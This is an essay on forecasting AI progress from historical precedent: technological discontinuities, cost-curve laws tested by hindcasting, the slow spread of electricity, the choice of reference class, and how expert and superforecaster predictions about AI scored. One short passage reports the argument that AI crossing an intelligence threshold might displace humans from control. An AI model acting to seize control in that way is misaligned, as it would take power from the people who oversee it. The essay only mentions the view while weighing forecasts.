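AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search for past cases to learn how often technologies leap ahead. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. The bounty was $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers then looked for historical data on something measurable in each area, which left them with 38 trends, from the height of the tallest structure to the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

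They measured a jump in years, using the pace of progress up to that point:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that takes it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counts as large, and also as robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from the earlier trend and isn't an odd point in messy data.

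AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at 38 trends and found 88 jumps that put a trend more than ten years ahead. Only 14 of these jumps were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 of the trends (32 percent) and came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend.

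The 32 percent figure can't be the base rate for technologies in general, because the team was looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. The events also overlap, since four of the ten came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

The forecast these trends give for AI depends on the question. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that the average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would give an AI measure about a 1 percent chance of one in the next ten years. But such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the trends, so 14 percent is the better starting point for forecasting whether AI will reach some milestone by a jump, regardless of when.

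The count also depends on which curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. Warship sizes fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, here in the late 1860s. On that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships later fell behind the hyperbola, and on many measures nobody built one bigger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

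People who expect gradual AI progress can point out that neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump. Ratings of the best chess program rose so steadily that a score four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of trend, but the contest it won had just two earlier years of data, too few to support a firm conclusion.

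People who expect a leap can point to nuclear weapons, which relied on a newly discovered physical process and a chain reaction that works only above a critical mass. They suspect general intelligence has a similar threshold. They can also cite Grace, who found that large jumps were more common than expected and often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. After physicists found the superconductor that made the largest jump, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

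The Atlantic crossing shows how progress can be both gradual and sudden. Airplanes improved gradually from 1903, but none could cross the ocean nonstop until 1919. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped in one day. Anyone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted this. AI could make a similar jump in jobs that need many steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes a 20-step job without error 12 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time does so 82 percent of the time. An AI system's accuracy at each step may therefore improve smoothly while its usefulness to an employer rises sharply within a year.

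### Cost curves tested on past data

Forecasters can test smooth trends much more thoroughly than jumps. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared formulas for the falling cost of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer. The two best known are

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here *t* is time, *x* is the total number of units ever made, and the other letters are constants fitted to each technology. Under this general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time *x* doubles, perhaps because producers improve with experience.

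The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting, a temporal hold-out repeated many times. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to then, forecast every later year and compared the forecasts with the real costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If *x* grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with *a* equal to *wg*. A formula that combined both laws fitted the past well but made large, inconsistent errors on later data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it for overfitting, which a check of in-sample fit would have missed.

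Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. A forecast based on data up to 2009 put household solar electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030, it was 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned such errors into probabilities. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, in which each year adds the average trend plus a random shock that never wears off. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error *h* years ahead is

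expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The *h* inside the brackets arises because new shocks accumulate, and the h²/m arises from misestimating the trend, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts.

For solar panels, *K* was 0.15 and *m* was 33. For a forecast 17 years ahead, from 2013 to 2030, the formula gives a squared error of 0.0225 × 25.8, or 0.58, so the typical error is 0.76 in logarithms. Real errors were larger because good years tend to follow good years, and allowing for this raises the typical error to about 1.03. The forecast trend, a decline of 10 percent a year, takes the price from 82 cents per watt to about 15 cents, a fall of 1.7 in logarithms. The price would stay at 82 cents or higher only if the error were at least 1.65 times the typical size, which has about a 5 percent chance of happening.

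A forecaster can believe the 5 percent because Farmer and Lafond checked the method on many other technologies. They could make 8,212 hindcasts, 6,391 of them no more than 20 years ahead, and the errors spread out about as predicted. Those forecasts overlap heavily, so the effective sample is closer to the 53 technologies they came from, 39 of which are chemicals or metals. Farmer and Lafond also chose the allowance for good and bad runs to match the errors, so that one number was not tested on separate data.

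A more serious weakness is that the test left out 13 of the original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One of them was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out, so the test shows only how well the method works for technologies that turn out to improve. Experts did badly on nuclear power too, and for decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

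Annual cost data make this kind of test possible because each technology produces a new result every year. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by some date produces only one result, so it can't be used to estimate a typical error.

AI's own prices are a better target, but they have fallen much faster than the prices of the technologies tested. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI employee's estimate that the price of AI models fell 99 percent in 18 months, or about 95 percent a year. Solar power took almost 40 years to fall that much. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, fell about 57 percent a year. Technologies whose prices fell faster also had larger shocks, and extending that relation to AI gives a typical error of a factor of ten after one year. The relation may well not hold at AI's rate, but an analyst who used solar's error bars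 for AI would be much too confident.

Trends can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into space has fallen faster with experience since about 2010. A forecaster has to decide whether the recent or the long-run pace will continue, and forecasts can overestimate or underestimate progress. At long horizons, the 53 technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. In a 2021 test on six energy technologies, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews, costs fell faster than forecast by both the experts and the formulas.

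Forecasts of which inventions will arrive have a poorer record. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, looks at 100 innovations the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Business computers and satellite broadcasting arrived as forecast, but human hibernation did not. A panel later judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. If that meant a 90 percent chance for each, their Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50 percent. The score is rough because the wording is ambiguous and the panelists often disagreed.

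### Electricity and the slow spread of AI

AI could improve quickly and still take a long time to change the economy. The usual precedent is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990, when people wondered why computers had not raised productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power driving machines in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and productivity rose rapidly in the following decade.

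David's explanation was that owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the factory around the work. Doing so often required a new building, and few owners would scrap a usable one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found the leakage in the civil-war forecasts, applied this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They separate progress in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, firms and regulators change how they work, so they expect large economic effects to take decades. Rapid gains on benchmarks therefore don't contradict their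 forecast.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts, reports that AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent. That was about three years after ChatGPT came out. Electricity took about 17 years from the opening of Edison's power station to reach 5 percent of factory power. The comparison favors AI, because asking a chatbot for help with a letter is much easier than rewiring a factory, and people could use the chatbot on phones and computers they already had.

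The same review reports no large effects yet on economic output or employment, perhaps because the gains so far are small. If AI saved a quarter of the time on the 5.7 percent of tasks it assisted, output per hour would rise by 1.4 percent, or about half a percentage point a year over three years. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary fluctuations. If AI assisted 12 percent of tasks, as Todd forecast for 2027, the gain would be 3 percent.

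This is weak evidence for the slow view, though, because people with much faster forecasts expected the same thing. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but also that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Since both views predicted this observation, its likelihood ratio is near 1. Evidence will distinguish the views only when one predicts a large effect and the other doesn't, perhaps around 2030.

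AI revenue is growing faster than the electricity precedent would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. That is only about 0.1 percent of world output, so large effects could still take a long time, but firms are paying for AI before they have reorganized around it.

### Technology, growth revolution or new species

Forecasting from any of the precedents above assumes that AI is a technology like others. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called it "more profound than fire or electricity," a remark that opens *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Some people therefore compare AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, after which the whole economy grew faster. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, the same kind of curve that fitted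 warships. Forecasters who extend this curve expect growth to accelerate again, with or without a sudden jump.

Others compare AI with the arrival of a new intelligent species. One argument in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is that humans share 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees but are vastly more powerful, which "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold. On this view, AI that crosses that threshold might, unlike the electric motor, displace humans from control.

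The classes differ greatly in size, with hundreds of technologies, two widely accepted growth revolutions and one species that came to dominate the planet. It is also easy to select cases for the last class based on their known outcomes. If it included Neanderthals, who were intelligent but died out, the record would look quite different.

Critics say that each side picks the reference class that suits it. They object most to the reply that AI is different, because a believer can answer any precedent by imagining a system capable enough to be an exception, and no one can refute a claim about a future system by pointing to today's AI. They add that historians with full archives still disagree about the causes of events, so an abstract argument about something unprecedented deserves even less confidence.

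The best reason to forecast AI differently from earlier technologies is that it can do some mental work itself. Electricity replaced muscle and steam, and the telephone carried human speech, but neither could think. So the fact that they didn't automate all mental work is weak evidence about whether AI will. Saying that AI is different is still a poor argument unless the forecaster names the difference and what it changes. For instance, if AI can do research, that is a reason to expect faster progress in AI, but not a reason to expect hospitals to change their procedures any sooner.

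A forecaster can assign weights to several reference classes instead of picking one. Suppose the chance that world growth exceeds 10 percent a year by 2046 is 1 percent if AI resembles past technologies, 40 percent if it resembles the growth revolutions and 60 percent if it resembles a new species. With weights of 70, 25 and 5 percent, the overall chance is about 14 percent. With weights of 90, 8 and 2 percent, it is about 5 percent. Historical cases can help estimate the chance within each class, at least for technologies, but they offer almost no help in setting the weights, so most of the disagreement is about the weights.

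The weights can change over time. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes transformative from radically transformative AI and discusses whether one must come before the other. If AI first passes through a stage like that of electricity, slow adoption in 2026 would be weak evidence about 2040.

### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

People have made enough dated forecasts about AI to score some of them. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast a range of dangers and technologies. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31 (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*), a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

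Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. Three concerned scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

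| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual results between two and four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this assumes the questions were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is closer to one result than four.

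On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only where progress was fast. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

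Todd's review covers later forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 would have worked quite well. These are some of the results:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
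| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: longest task AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long it takes a person, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

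Specialists also expected AI to progress far more slowly in mathematics than it did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

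There are reasons to be cautious about the company leaders' record. When progress is fast, the highest forecasts will score well even if the method behind them is poor. The climate questions show the same effect in reverse. Leaders also know about unreleased models and decide when to release them, so some of their forecasts are closer to plans. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, chose which forecasts to review.

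The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a rare forecast of fast AI progress with many dated numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a predicted year of change would take about 18 months. In July they revised this to about 75 percent, or 16 months. The result depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category equally gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted, with the largest AI company forecast to earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

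### Did base rates cause the misses?

Superforecasters usually take the outside view, starting from a base rate and adjusting it, which partly explains their poor results on AI. In 2022, computers' long record of failure at Olympiad mathematics made a gold medal by 2025 look very unlikely, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance. But members of the public, most of whom don't work from base rates, underestimated AI about as badly. The AI researchers who chose 2054 knew the field from the inside and were still decades off.

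The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters beat neither rule across the 38 questions. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about rare events that did not occur and about quantities that change slowly. Base rates did well on those questions and on the economy, where forecasters correctly expected no large effects by 2026.

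AI forecasts often went wrong because of which part of the past they were based on. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to the older pace, so Todd chose forecasts about halfway between the two. The faster pace continued. Both trends came from AI's own history, so the mistake was in choosing which years to use as the reference class. Forecasters of space launches face a similar choice.

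The review also mentions the arithmetic error of expecting a benchmark score to rise by the same number of percentage points each year. A rise from 2 to 4 percent doubles the odds of success, and a similar increase in odds takes a system from 10 to about 20 percent. A straight-line forecast will therefore underestimate progress in the middle of the climb, however good the data. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the forecasts made after that were more accurate.

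Neither set of scores directly measures how much base rates contributed, because a probability doesn't include the reasoning behind it. But the tournament required participants to write down reasons meant to persuade others. A researcher could classify participants by whether those reasons relied on other technologies, AI's recent trend or an argument about how AI works, and then compare their scores. The people doing the classifying should not know which answers proved right.

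Accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk by 2100, so the results don't support choosing a view of AI's long-run danger by looking at who has forecast well so far. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.
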